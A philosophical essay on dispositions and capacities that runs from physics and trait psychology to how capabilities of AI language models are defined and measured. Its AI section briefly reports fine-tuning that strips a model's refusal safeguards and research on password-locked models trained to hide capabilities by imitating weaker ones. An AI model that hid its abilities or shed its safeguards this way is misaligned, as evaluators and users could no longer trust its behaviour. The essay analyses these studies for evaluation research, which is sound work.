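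Suppose a sledge with a mass of 10 kilograms stands on frictionless ice. One rope pulls it east with 30 newtons and another pulls it north with 40. If only the first rope pulled, the sledge would move 1.5 metres east in the first second. If only the second pulled, it would move 2 metres north. With both pulling, it goes neither due east nor due north. Forces add like arrows laid end to end, so the total is

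*√(30² + 40²) = 50 newtons*

in a direction between the two, nearer to north. The sledge accelerates at 50/10 = 5 metres per second squared and covers 2.5 metres in the first second. We could not have predicted this if each rope's pull had changed unpredictably when the other joined in.

Hüttemann says that in such a case each disposition is *partially* manifest. Others, such as George Molnar and Stephen Mumford, prefer to say that each is fully manifest, because its manifestation is its contribution, which never changes. Hüttemann thinks this difference is largely terminological, but he does not think of a contribution as an extra thing between a disposition and its effect.

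If the ropes pull in opposite directions with 30 newtons each, the sledge does not move. There is still good reason to think that both ropes are pulling on it, although a sceptic might say that the only real force is the total, which is zero. Both ropes are taut, and they stretch the sledge slightly, which would not happen if nobody were pulling it. If we cut one rope, the sledge moves off at once.

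Outside physics, rules of this kind are often missing. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a project in Tennessee in the 1980s, in which pupils in smaller classes did better than pupils in larger ones. In the mid-1990s California planned to reduce its class sizes too. Perhaps small classes have a capacity to help children learn, but they also require more teachers, and if a state has to hire inexperienced ones in a hurry, pupils may lose as much from poorer teaching as they gain from smaller classes. Nobody can add the effects of class size and teaching skill the way we add vectors. The objection from Earman and Roberts still has force in such cases, because we can predict little from a capacity whose contribution we cannot calculate.

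### How much metaphysics the argument supports

Cartwright explains why laboratory results hold elsewhere by saying that causes have capacities that hold elsewhere. This claim could be false of a particular cause, and sometimes it is. For example, morphine's capacity to make people drowsy does not carry over to mice. Her explanation therefore differs from the candidate's answer, although it might seem to be the same answer on a larger scale.

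Hüttemann thinks the argument supports less than many defenders of powers want. It requires properties that a thing can have without fully displaying them, which is enough to make them dispositions. It does not require that a disposition *cause* its manifestation, so he calls this a return of powers but not of *causal* powers. For example, we can say that charged particles are disposed to accelerate in an electric field without using the word "cause", and he thinks we lose nothing by leaving it out.

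It also does not bring back the powers that the mechanical philosophers rejected. Suárez defined a cause as something that makes being flow into something else, and nobody who defends dispositions today means anything so strong. Newton's contemporaries saw mathematical laws as a replacement for scholastic forms and qualities, whereas Hüttemann's dispositions are dispositions to behave as an equation describes. A single equation can cover endlessly many cases. The gas law, for example, gives a temperature for every combination of pressure and volume, so a gas's disposition to follow it is much more definite than a power to give light or cause sleep.

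Hüttemann concludes that dispositions are real and irreducible, but the argument from extrapolation cannot by itself show that they are irreducible. D. M. Armstrong, who identified fragility with a structure, could agree that something stays the same when we take a stone out of the vacuum, but say that it is a categorical property of the stone. To rule this out, Hüttemann relies on the failure of other philosophers' attempts to reduce dispositions to categorical properties.

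Cummins's kind of analysis can help us find out which capacity carries over from one species to another. If we had studied morphine only in people and recorded only that it made them drowsy, we would have wrongly expected it to make mice drowsy too. But morphine has the same effect on single cells in both species. To predict what it will do to a whole animal, we also need to know which of the animal's cells have the receptor and what those cells do.

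## Character traits and intelligence as explanations of what people do

Pharmacologists can trace morphine's power to relieve pain to one receptor, and they have tested this in mice bred without it. Psychologists have nothing comparable for most of the tendencies they attribute to people. Suppose a woman often talks to strangers on trains, and her friends say she does it because she is extraverted. If we ask how they know, they answer that she talks to strangers. Critics say that trait psychologists, who study lasting differences in how people think, feel and act, often reason in the same circular way.

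Most trait psychologists use the five-factor model, in which people differ mainly in neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low spirits), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Psychologists found these factors by asking people to describe themselves or others and seeing which descriptions go together. Someone who says on a questionnaire that she likes parties will usually also say she makes friends easily, so both answers count towards extraversion. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* objects that psychologists then use the factor to explain the behaviours from which they derived it.

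Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, uses the phrase "verbal magic", which he takes from the psychologist J. R. Maze, for explanations open to the dormitive objection, such as the claim that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive. He also accuses trait psychologists of *reification*, which here means mistaking a relation for a property. If Anna is different from Ben, there is no "difference" inside Anna. Boag thinks a tendency to talk to strangers is likewise a relation between a person and what she does in certain situations, so it cannot be something in her that makes her do it. To count as a cause, a trait would need features that we could describe without mentioning the behaviour.

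His main target is *Trait explanations in personality psychology* (McCrae and Costa, 1995). McCrae and Costa agree that a summary of someone's behaviour cannot explain that behaviour. They define a trait as an underlying disposition, which psychologists infer from behaviour. It contributes to what people do partly by shaping their habits, attitudes and skills. For example, a sociable child may spend more time in company, get good at conversation and so find it easy to talk to strangers thirty years later. McCrae and Costa also hold that a trait explanation must have "surplus meaning", which means we can use it to predict things we have not yet observed. They do not identify traits with brain mechanisms, since a Martian with a quite different nervous system might be extraverted too.

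Boag replies that predicting behaviour is not the same as knowing its cause. He thinks that if psychologists can detect a trait only through behaviour and experience, its existence is as immune to contrary evidence as the soul's.

His demand for a description that leaves out the trait's effects would also rule out electric charge as a cause. His complaint about evidence is better, but, as with the sleeping drug, its strength depends on what we are trying to explain. Suppose we want to know why the woman spoke to a particular man on Tuesday. Her behaviour on other days is separate evidence that she is extraverted, and it counts against the possibility that she was only asking for directions. But if we want to know why she *generally* seeks company, "because she is extraverted" is as empty as the answer Molière's candidate gave. McCrae and Costa partly concede this when they say that, taken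 in isolation, explaining a pattern of aggressive behaviour by a trait of aggressiveness would perhaps be circular.

The German-born psychologist Hans Eysenck tried to explain the general pattern. He proposed that extraverts have a cerebral cortex that is hard to arouse because of a sluggish system in the brainstem. The evidence has been mixed, but researchers can test the idea without counting extraverts' conversations on trains. Boag accepts such theories as possible explanations, though he says the cause would then be the biology, not the trait. This repeats the argument about fragility and molecular bonding, and it is no stronger for people than for glass. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* also denies that psychologists must either reduce traits to material causes or admit that traits explain nothing.

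### Honest on Monday, dishonest on Tuesday

Without consistent behaviour, trait psychologists would have nothing to explain. In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. Some could change their answers while marking their own tests, and others could keep coins they were supposed to return. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely than other children to be dishonest in another. The correlations between different tests were mostly around 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May accepted that the tests had something in common, but denied that it was an inner entity operating independently of the situation.

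A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, it means that 60% of those who cheat on the first will cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who were honest the first time. A teacher who predicted the second result from the first would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between questionnaire scores and behaviour, seldom exceeded about 0.3. Many readers concluded that situations determine what people do and that traits are largely something observers read into behaviour. The philosopher John Doris later used such findings against theories of virtue. In *Character and Consistency*, he argues that explanations by traits are very often inadequate because human behaviour is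 so sensitive to the situation.

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that psychologists had been looking at too few occasions. He had people record their feelings and behaviour over several weeks. One day's record often predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days agreed closely with averages over other days.

The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose we score how talkative people are on various occasions, and scores on any two occasions correlate at *r*. We can think of each score as the person's usual level plus something peculiar to the occasion. If the scores have a variance of 1, the usual level contributes *r* of it and the occasion contributes 1 − *r*. When we average over *k* occasions, the usual level stays as it was, but the peculiarities partly cancel and contribute only (1 − *r*)/*k*. The correlation between one such average and another, from *k* new occasions,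 is therefore

*r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20, it gives

*(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4 / 4.8 = 0.83*

Mischel's low correlations and Epstein's high ones are compatible, because behaviour that looks almost random from one occasion to the next can have a very stable average. How talkative a colleague was last month is a good guide to how talkative she will be over the next month.

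Predicting what she will do this afternoon is much harder. On the same assumptions, the average of twenty earlier occasions correlates with her behaviour on a single new one at 0.2/√0.24, or 0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. Even with unlimited records we could account for only a fifth of it, because the other four fifths comes from differences between occasions.

The formula also doesn't explain why the average is stable. A barman may be talkative on all twenty occasions because we watched him at work, where he would lose his job if he ignored the customers. The woman on the train may be talkative because she enjoys company. Both could have averages that correlate at 0.83 with later ones. And the average cannot have caused any of the acts it was calculated from.

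Psychologists can partly separate the effects of person and situation by studying many people in the same range of situations. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes a study in which Dutch and Italian students reported how they behaved in different situations. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 12% of the variation in the five factors, and differences between situations for about another 12%. A further 12% came from the combination of person and situation. For example, one person may be agreeable in a quarrel and disagreeable in a game, while another does the opposite. In a second Dutch study, which added reports by people who knew the students, the combination accounted for about 20% of the variation, the person for about 20% and the situation for about 12%.

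These results suggest that many tendencies are narrower than the words we use for them. "Agreeable", like "fragile", does not specify the stimulus, so two people with the same agreeableness score may be agreeable in different situations. Someone's disposition to give way in quarrels is real and can explain why she gave way in a particular quarrel, even if she is ruthless at cards.

Later evidence has mostly supported Epstein about averages. In 2009 William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined fifteen studies in which people reported several times a day how they were behaving. People's scores on trait questionnaires correlated with their average behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56, well above what Mischel had found for single acts. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 189 studies, with more than 178,000 people, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues examined whether people keep their place relative to others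 over the years. The stability of people's rankings rose steadily until young adulthood and then levelled off. Few psychologists now deny that people differ in lasting ways, but it does not follow that these differences have the same internal cause in each person.

### Where is Einstein's intelligence?

Intelligence testing is the clearest example. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, underlies them all. In a simple modern version, a person's expected score on test *j* is

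*expected score = λⱼ × g*

where *λⱼ* is the test's loading, which measures how closely it depends on *g*. If we scale all the scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Among people with the same *g*, the two tests should not correlate at all. Psychologists call *g* a latent variable, because they infer it from scores and never observe it directly.

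Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that even a perfectly fitting model does not imply that *g* is something in a person's head that helps him answer the questions. Suppose John's level of intelligence goes with a 0.7 probability of answering a certain question correctly. This may mean that John himself has a 70% chance of getting it right, or that 70% of people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. A psychologist who tests each person once will get the same data either way, and on the second reading nothing about John corresponds to the 0.7.

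Borsboom and colleagues then ask what part general intelligence would play while Albert Einstein worked out how to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence does not appear in this account. They conclude that it explains differences between people but is not one of the steps by which any of them reaches an answer.

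Two parts of their argument are weak. They say that Einstein's level of intelligence cannot be a cause because it is constant and so does not vary along with anything. But a wire's resistance may stay constant for years and still help determine whether a fuse melts. They also point out that the story of what Einstein did leaves out his intelligence, but this does not show that his intelligence was irrelevant, just as a list of the bonds that gave way in a glass does not show that its fragility was irrelevant. Perhaps Einstein's intelligence consisted in how well he carried out the steps in the story.

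A stronger part of the argument is that differences between people may not match how any one person works. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give typing as an example. Across a group, faster typists usually make fewer mistakes, because they are better at typing. But a typist who is forced to go faster will make more mistakes, so the group result does not predict what happens when one person speeds up.

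The same can happen with factors. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which researchers gave each simulated person a different factor structure, so that one factor governed one person's scores over time and two or more governed another's. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people at a single moment very well, although it was wrong about most of them as individuals. Real people may also fail the same question for different reasons. For example, John may have trouble remembering a pattern, while his equally intelligent nephew Peter may have trouble imagining it rotated.

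We know that adding ten centimetres to one person's height has the same effect as a ten-centimetre difference between two people. If Einstein had worn platform shoes, he could have reached a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. With intelligence, we would still have to find out whether making Einstein less intelligent would make him answer as John does, because comparing the two men does not show this.

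The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if *g* causes differences in a population, changing it must make a difference to at least some individual. Borsboom (2015) pointed out in his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, that a person's *g* score only gives his position relative to other people. If John is one standard deviation above the average, his score is 1. We could reduce it to 0 by damaging his brain, but we could also leave John alone and raise everybody else until the average reached his level. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey after the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, but he would have lost it if somebody else had ridden faster, even if his own ride had been exactly the same.

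Treating *g* as purely relative answers Weinberger, but it makes *g* unsuitable for the explanations people usually want from it. If everyone else's ability rose, John's relative standing would fall, but he could still solve the puzzle. Borsboom agrees that the purely relative reading is unsatisfying, since it makes little sense to look for genes for intelligence if one is interested only in rankings.

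Comparisons between people can sometimes show what happens in them. *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for* observes that an experiment on different people can reveal an average causal effect. The trial of the sleeping drug did so, but only because the drug was assigned at random, and nobody assigns intelligence at random. Doctors learned that smoking causes cancer without random assignment, by studying people who chose whether to smoke, but they also had a definite habit to study and could look for its effects in the lungs.

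### Tendencies that keep one another going

The tests might also correlate without any common cause. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows how this could happen if mental abilities help one another to develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and she learns more words by reading.

A simple version of the idea has only two abilities, vocabulary and reading. Suppose each child has a separate basic level for each ability, and each ability's final level is its own basic level plus half the final level of the other. Four equally common types of child then develop as follows.

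| Basic vocabulary | Basic reading | Final vocabulary | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The basic levels have a correlation of 0, since a child with a high level of one is as likely as not to have a low level of the other. The final levels have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who saw only the final scores could explain them equally well by a general factor with a loading of about 0.89 on each test, even though none of these children has such a factor.

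We could tell the two explanations apart by teaching some of the children new words. If their reading later improves, the abilities are probably connected directly. If both abilities depend only on a common cause, teaching vocabulary should not affect reading. Both explanations could also be partly true, because children may differ in some general advantage, such as good nutrition, and also have abilities that reinforce one another.

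Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, apply a similar idea to personality. They think liking people and liking parties are directly connected, since somebody who dislikes people will hardly enjoy a party, whereas on the usual view the two go together because extraversion causes both. A woman who likes company goes out more, makes friends and gets more invitations, and on their view "extraversion" is a name for this self-sustaining pattern.

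Wilt (2012) replies that this leaves out theories like Eysenck's, in which differences in how the nervous system works are the common cause. Wilt agrees that psychologists should not treat a statistical factor as a thing in its own right. But the physiological theories need better support, and Mottus (2020) notes that psychologists know of few causes specific to any one broad trait. It therefore seems best to leave open whether extraversion has a single basis.

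Extraversion might explain something even if it is only a composite of several parts. van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, argue that a composite can be causally relevant if its parts affect an outcome through it. For example, a university may admit everyone whose exam marks add up to 240. A student's chemistry mark helps her get in only by raising the total, and it makes no difference which subject the marks come from. If a firm hires people for their overall sociability, extraversion could matter in the same way. But not every outcome depends on the composite. A woman who is invited to a wedding because she once helped the bride move house owes the invitation to one friendly act, not to her overall level of extraversion.

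### Must a trait have been shown?

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?* (2017), Alvarez argues that a person cannot be generous without ever having shown generosity. She also finds that traits lack the fairly definite stimuli and causal bases of dispositions such as elasticity, and concludes that philosophers should reconsider whether traits are dispositions.

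If she is right about showing, calling people generous partly means that they have acted or felt generously before. Their generosity could then help explain their latest gift, but not their first. This would also help explain the suspicion of circularity, which people feel more strongly about traits than about fragility.

The requirement that a trait must already have been shown may come from the evidence we rely on, however. A manufacturer can tell that an unbroken glass is fragile by testing others from the same batch, but we can't learn a person's character by testing other people, so we have to wait and see what the person does. Imagine an exact copy of a generous woman, made a second ago. The copy has never given anyone anything, but she is about to react to a beggar exactly as the original would. If we call her generous already, then people can have a trait before they show it. Alvarez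 would presumably say that she is only *going* to be generous. Ordinary usage does not clearly settle the matter, though it is hard to see what the copy lacks that could affect what she does.

Webber (2013), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, questions a different assumption, that a trait is a tendency to react to a situation with a certain kind of behaviour. He thinks many traits are closer to what psychologists call attitudes, lasting ways of valuing or disvaluing something. This affects how we should read Hartshorne and May. A child may cheat on a test because she is afraid of her father and still return a coin because she cares about its owner. The researchers would score her as inconsistent, although she may have cared about the same things on both days. Knowing what she worries about and later regrets would give us evidence about her character besides the acts we want to explain.

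## What it means to say that an AI model has a capability

Researchers can make a hundred copies of a language model and ask every copy the same question, which psychologists cannot do with a child. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can also reword the question and ask it again, and the model will have learned nothing from the earlier attempts.

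A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in training, largely by having the model predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Given a prompt, such as a question, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure picks one of the more likely tokens, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

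AI researchers call what a model can do its capabilities. Suppose a model has correctly added 900 out of 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers. If we say that it can add such numbers, we imply that it would also get most other pairs right, however somebody words the question, and that it did not get the 900 right by luck or copying. We can also say that a model can do something nobody has asked it to do, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone strikes it.

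### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin's definition, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, takes the model to be the function that its weights and design determine. It treats everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the procedure for picking tokens and any filter on the output. A model may have a capability that it does not show under a badly worded prompt, just as someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in bad light. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) use the same division to describe tests of AI systems in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

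We might then say that a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it does it reliably. The word "reliably" excludes a program that picks every token at random, even though it would occasionally produce the right answer to any question. But the definition is still too broad. Suppose a prompt instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will give the correct answer every time, but this wouldn't be evidence that it can add.

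Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

*A model can X if and only if there are background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X-ing, then the model succeeds in X-ing.*

For short, they say that the model succeeds if it "tries", though they do not claim that it has a will. They suggest a test for trying that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. A model that is trying to add will give a new answer when we replace 23 with 24, and the same answer when we write "plus" instead of the plus sign. The model in the example fails because it also outputs 57 for 24 and 34.

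A model can also try and fail. An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs that are not attempts and score the rest. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and answers 38 of the other 40 correctly, an ordinary test gives it 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the success rate among attempts when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, since these may be the easy ones.

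The definition can be challenged where it relies on the best explanation of an output. A model might give 58 for 23 plus 34 and 59 for 24 plus 34, and always be one too high. We could say that it is trying to add the two numbers and failing, or that it is succeeding in adding the two numbers plus one. Either way, it passes the test for trying. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not settle what a model is doing, and that researchers may have to look at its internal calculations. They also accept that their test does not suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence matters, so it is hard to find changes that should leave the output the same.

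Another difficulty concerns models that never try. Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Suppose this training worked so well that no prompt could get a certain model to write hate speech. Many people would say that the model can no longer write it, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some suitable attempt be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. This gives the right verdict, but it makes whether a model *can* do something depend partly on how likely it is to do it. Their definition was attractive because it kept the two separate.

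The phrase "there are background conditions" may also be too permissive, because a prompt can supply part of the ability. If the prompt contains the answer, the test for trying will usually expose this. But a model might be able to translate a rare language well only when the prompt contains a grammar and dictionary, and be unable to translate it at all otherwise. It seems best to follow Lewis's advice about wrapped glasses and describe the disposition more exactly, as the ability to translate the language *when it has the grammar*.

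### Masks, finks and mimics in testing

A poor prompt can hide a model's capability, just as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith, and it solved 17.7%. When they put the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer, the model wrote out its working and solved 78.7%. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score was not the limit of what the model could do. Current models commonly write out their working without being prompted to, but evaluators still have to ask whether a different set-up would reveal more capability.

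One could object that the extra words provided an aid rather than removed an obstacle, as paper does for a person who can multiply 27 by 32 only in writing. Both descriptions fit, and the difference matters only if we leave the conditions unstated. The model could solve most of the problems when it wrote out the steps, but few when it did not.

A filter that blocks harmful outputs is a clearer mask. Harding and Sharadin say that the model behind a perfect filter keeps its capability, although the model and filter together lack it. Trained refusal is in the model's own weights, so it is less like packing material than like the internal supports that McKitrick imagined inside a glass, which may only mask the glass's fragility or may make it tough. Harding and Sharadin think that refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on what happens when it does. They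 point out that suitable prompts can get around the refusals and that a little further training easily undoes them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

Further training of this kind, which researchers call fine-tuning, changes the weights, so it raises the problem of the electro-fink. If a model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or installed a new one, as stroking a piece of iron can make it magnetic when it was not before. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model. They treat its success as indirect evidence about the original, provided the fine-tuning needed very little computing compared with what went into the original.

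Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about the world, so Qi and colleagues presumably revealed what GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to show some of its capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked model, without the password, on demonstrations of the task. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden capability completely. The same fine-tuning could also restore capabilities that the demonstrations did not cover, including some locked behind different passwords.

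This is good evidence that the training revealed these abilities, since demonstrations of one skill are unlikely to have taught the model another. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the locked model had its capabilities all along, because a prompt with the password is one possible background condition. Evaluators who do not know the password, or whether there is one, are in a worse position, but they could give the same demonstrations to a model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If the suspect model rises from 10% to 60% and the other only from 10% to 12%, most of the suspect model's gain cannot have come from what the demonstrations taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, and perhaps nobody can supply these for a task that a model does better than any human.

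A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, as the styrofoam dish mimics fragility without being fragile. Developers train models on so much text that a model may have already seen the test's questions and answers. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored about 97% on the Tübingen pairs, a set of questions about which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. But they also found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the dataset. Researchers can check for memorisation by giving a model part of an entry and seeing whether it completes the rest.

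The 97% was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could reason about causes, but it did not show that GPT-4 couldn't. A student who has already seen the exam paper may still know the subject, and we can find out by setting new questions. Sometimes the distinction between memorising answers and having the ability makes no practical difference. Harding and Sharadin imagine an auctioneer's assistant who has memorised which vases are forgeries. He will do his job perfectly well as long as he only has to judge those vases.

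### Ability as an estimate

Even when a model is trying and has not seen the questions, its percentage score depends on how hard they were. Psychologists who design tests deal with this by estimating a person's ability and each question's difficulty separately. They often assume that the probability of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and *a* is how sharply success falls off as questions get harder. Take a model with *θ* = 2 and let *a* = 1. On a question with *b* = 1, the probability of success is

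*1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73*

and on a question with *b* = 3 it is

*1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27*

When a question's difficulty equals the model's ability, the probability of a correct answer is one half. This model should score about 64% on a test with 80 of the easier questions and 20 of the harder ones, and about 36% on a test with 20 easier questions and 80 harder ones, although its ability is 2 in both cases.

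Researchers can't observe *θ* directly, so they estimate it by finding the value that best fits the model's successes and failures, much as they might work out a wire's resistance from the voltage and current. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the curve has roughly the right shape and a single number captures what makes questions hard.

Borsboom and colleagues questioned what such a probability means for one person, and the same doubt arises for one question. We can partly check this with a language model by giving it 100 questions with *b* = 1 and asking each of them 100 times. It may get every question right about 73 times, or it may always get the same 73 questions right and always fail the other 27. In the second case, the 27 must differ from the 73 in some way that *b* leaves out.

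### Eighteen scales

Test designers usually estimate difficulty from how many people get a question right. This works less well for AI, because a question that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. As a rule of thumb, one person in a thousand could answer a level 4 question.

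Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. GPT-4o rated every question on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions, although all five were co-authors. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, which much better models have since overtaken.

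A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions that demand no more on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if they had included the hardest of these questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40%, but the estimate would still have been 4.3.

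The ratings also point to a possible mimic, the familiarity of the questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.3% of the questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues attribute such high scores partly to how familiar the questions are. A question with many near copies on the internet is a poor test of thinking. However, the 98.3% does not show how many answers GPT-4o had memorised, because nobody in this case compared it with a score on equally hard new questions.

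To see whether the ratings could predict success, the researchers trained a separate statistical program for each model. Each program learned from questions whose results it was given, then estimated the probability that the model would answer other questions correctly, using their ratings and how easy their answers were to guess. The researchers measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5, and perfect predictions 1.

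The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average score as the prediction would give only 0.5, because every question would get the same probability. A stronger baseline, a language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The programs' probabilities were also close to the actual rates of success, with an average error of about 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

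These results support the scales, but they support claims about abilities less directly than they seem to. A model's abilities are the same for every question, so they cannot by themselves explain why it gets some right and others wrong. Differences in the questions' demands explain that. The model's abilities determine how demanding a question must be before the model is likely to fail, much as a wire's resistance determines how high the voltage must be before a fuse melts.

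### Is "its reasoning ability is high" a dormitive answer?

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, one of the smaller models in the study, had an estimated ability of 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.5 in reasoning about quantities. It solved 90.5% of the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark and 13.3% of the olympiad problems in OlymMATH Hard. Suppose it solves one of the olympiad problems and someone says it did so because its reasoning ability is high.

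We have plenty of evidence for this ability besides the problem in question, since the estimates come from the model's results on many others. But if we ask why the model does well on reasoning problems *in general*, those results are what we want to explain, and citing the ability is as empty as the answer Molière's candidate gave. McCrae and Costa's traits had the same weakness as explanations.

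The explanation also has rivals that could be true. The model might have memorised the solution, or guessed it, or the problem might have looked hard without requiring much reasoning. We can check these by looking for copies of the problem, changing its numbers and rating its demands. Sometimes a rival is correct. For example, a typical GSM8K problem has a demand of only 2 for reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the model's ability on this scale fell from 4.5 to 3, it would do about as well on such problems, whereas a fall to 1 would greatly affect its performance. Its success is therefore explained by a moderate ability to reason about quantities rather than a *high* one, just as a very delicate glass breaks under an ordinary blow because it is fragile, not because it is extremely fragile.

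Naming an ability can be still more informative when a model fails. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, complain that benchmark scores are "often descriptive but not diagnostic". A model may fail a reasoning task because it reasons badly or because it loses track of something earlier in the prompt. The DeepSeek model scored lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (59.1%), than on the easier OlymMATH problems (61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to the scientific knowledge that GPQA also requires. If they are right, giving the model the relevant facts should help it more than giving it longer to work, and this could be tested.

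The scales did respectably on new cases, with figures of 0.81 and 0.75. But these figures are for all 18 scales together, so they don't show that each scale measures a separate ability. Ratings for abstraction and logical reasoning, for example, rose and fell together across the questions.

The claim is weakest at identifying a basis for the capability. The rubrics describe questions, and two models could get the same scores through quite different calculations. In the study, scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for reasoning were higher in models that developers had trained to work through problems at length. We can learn from this which kinds of training to study, but not what to look for in the weights. The kind of analysis Cummins recommends would have to identify the simpler operations that make up the reasoning and explain how the model combines them.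 Researchers who study the internal features of models have only partly done this.

The dormitive virtue objection does not apply to "it solved this problem because its reasoning ability is high" if someone has measured that ability on other problems and ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. If the speaker has seen only this one solution, the explanation adds little to the fact that the model solved the problem.

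### How long a task can it finish?

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon used by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

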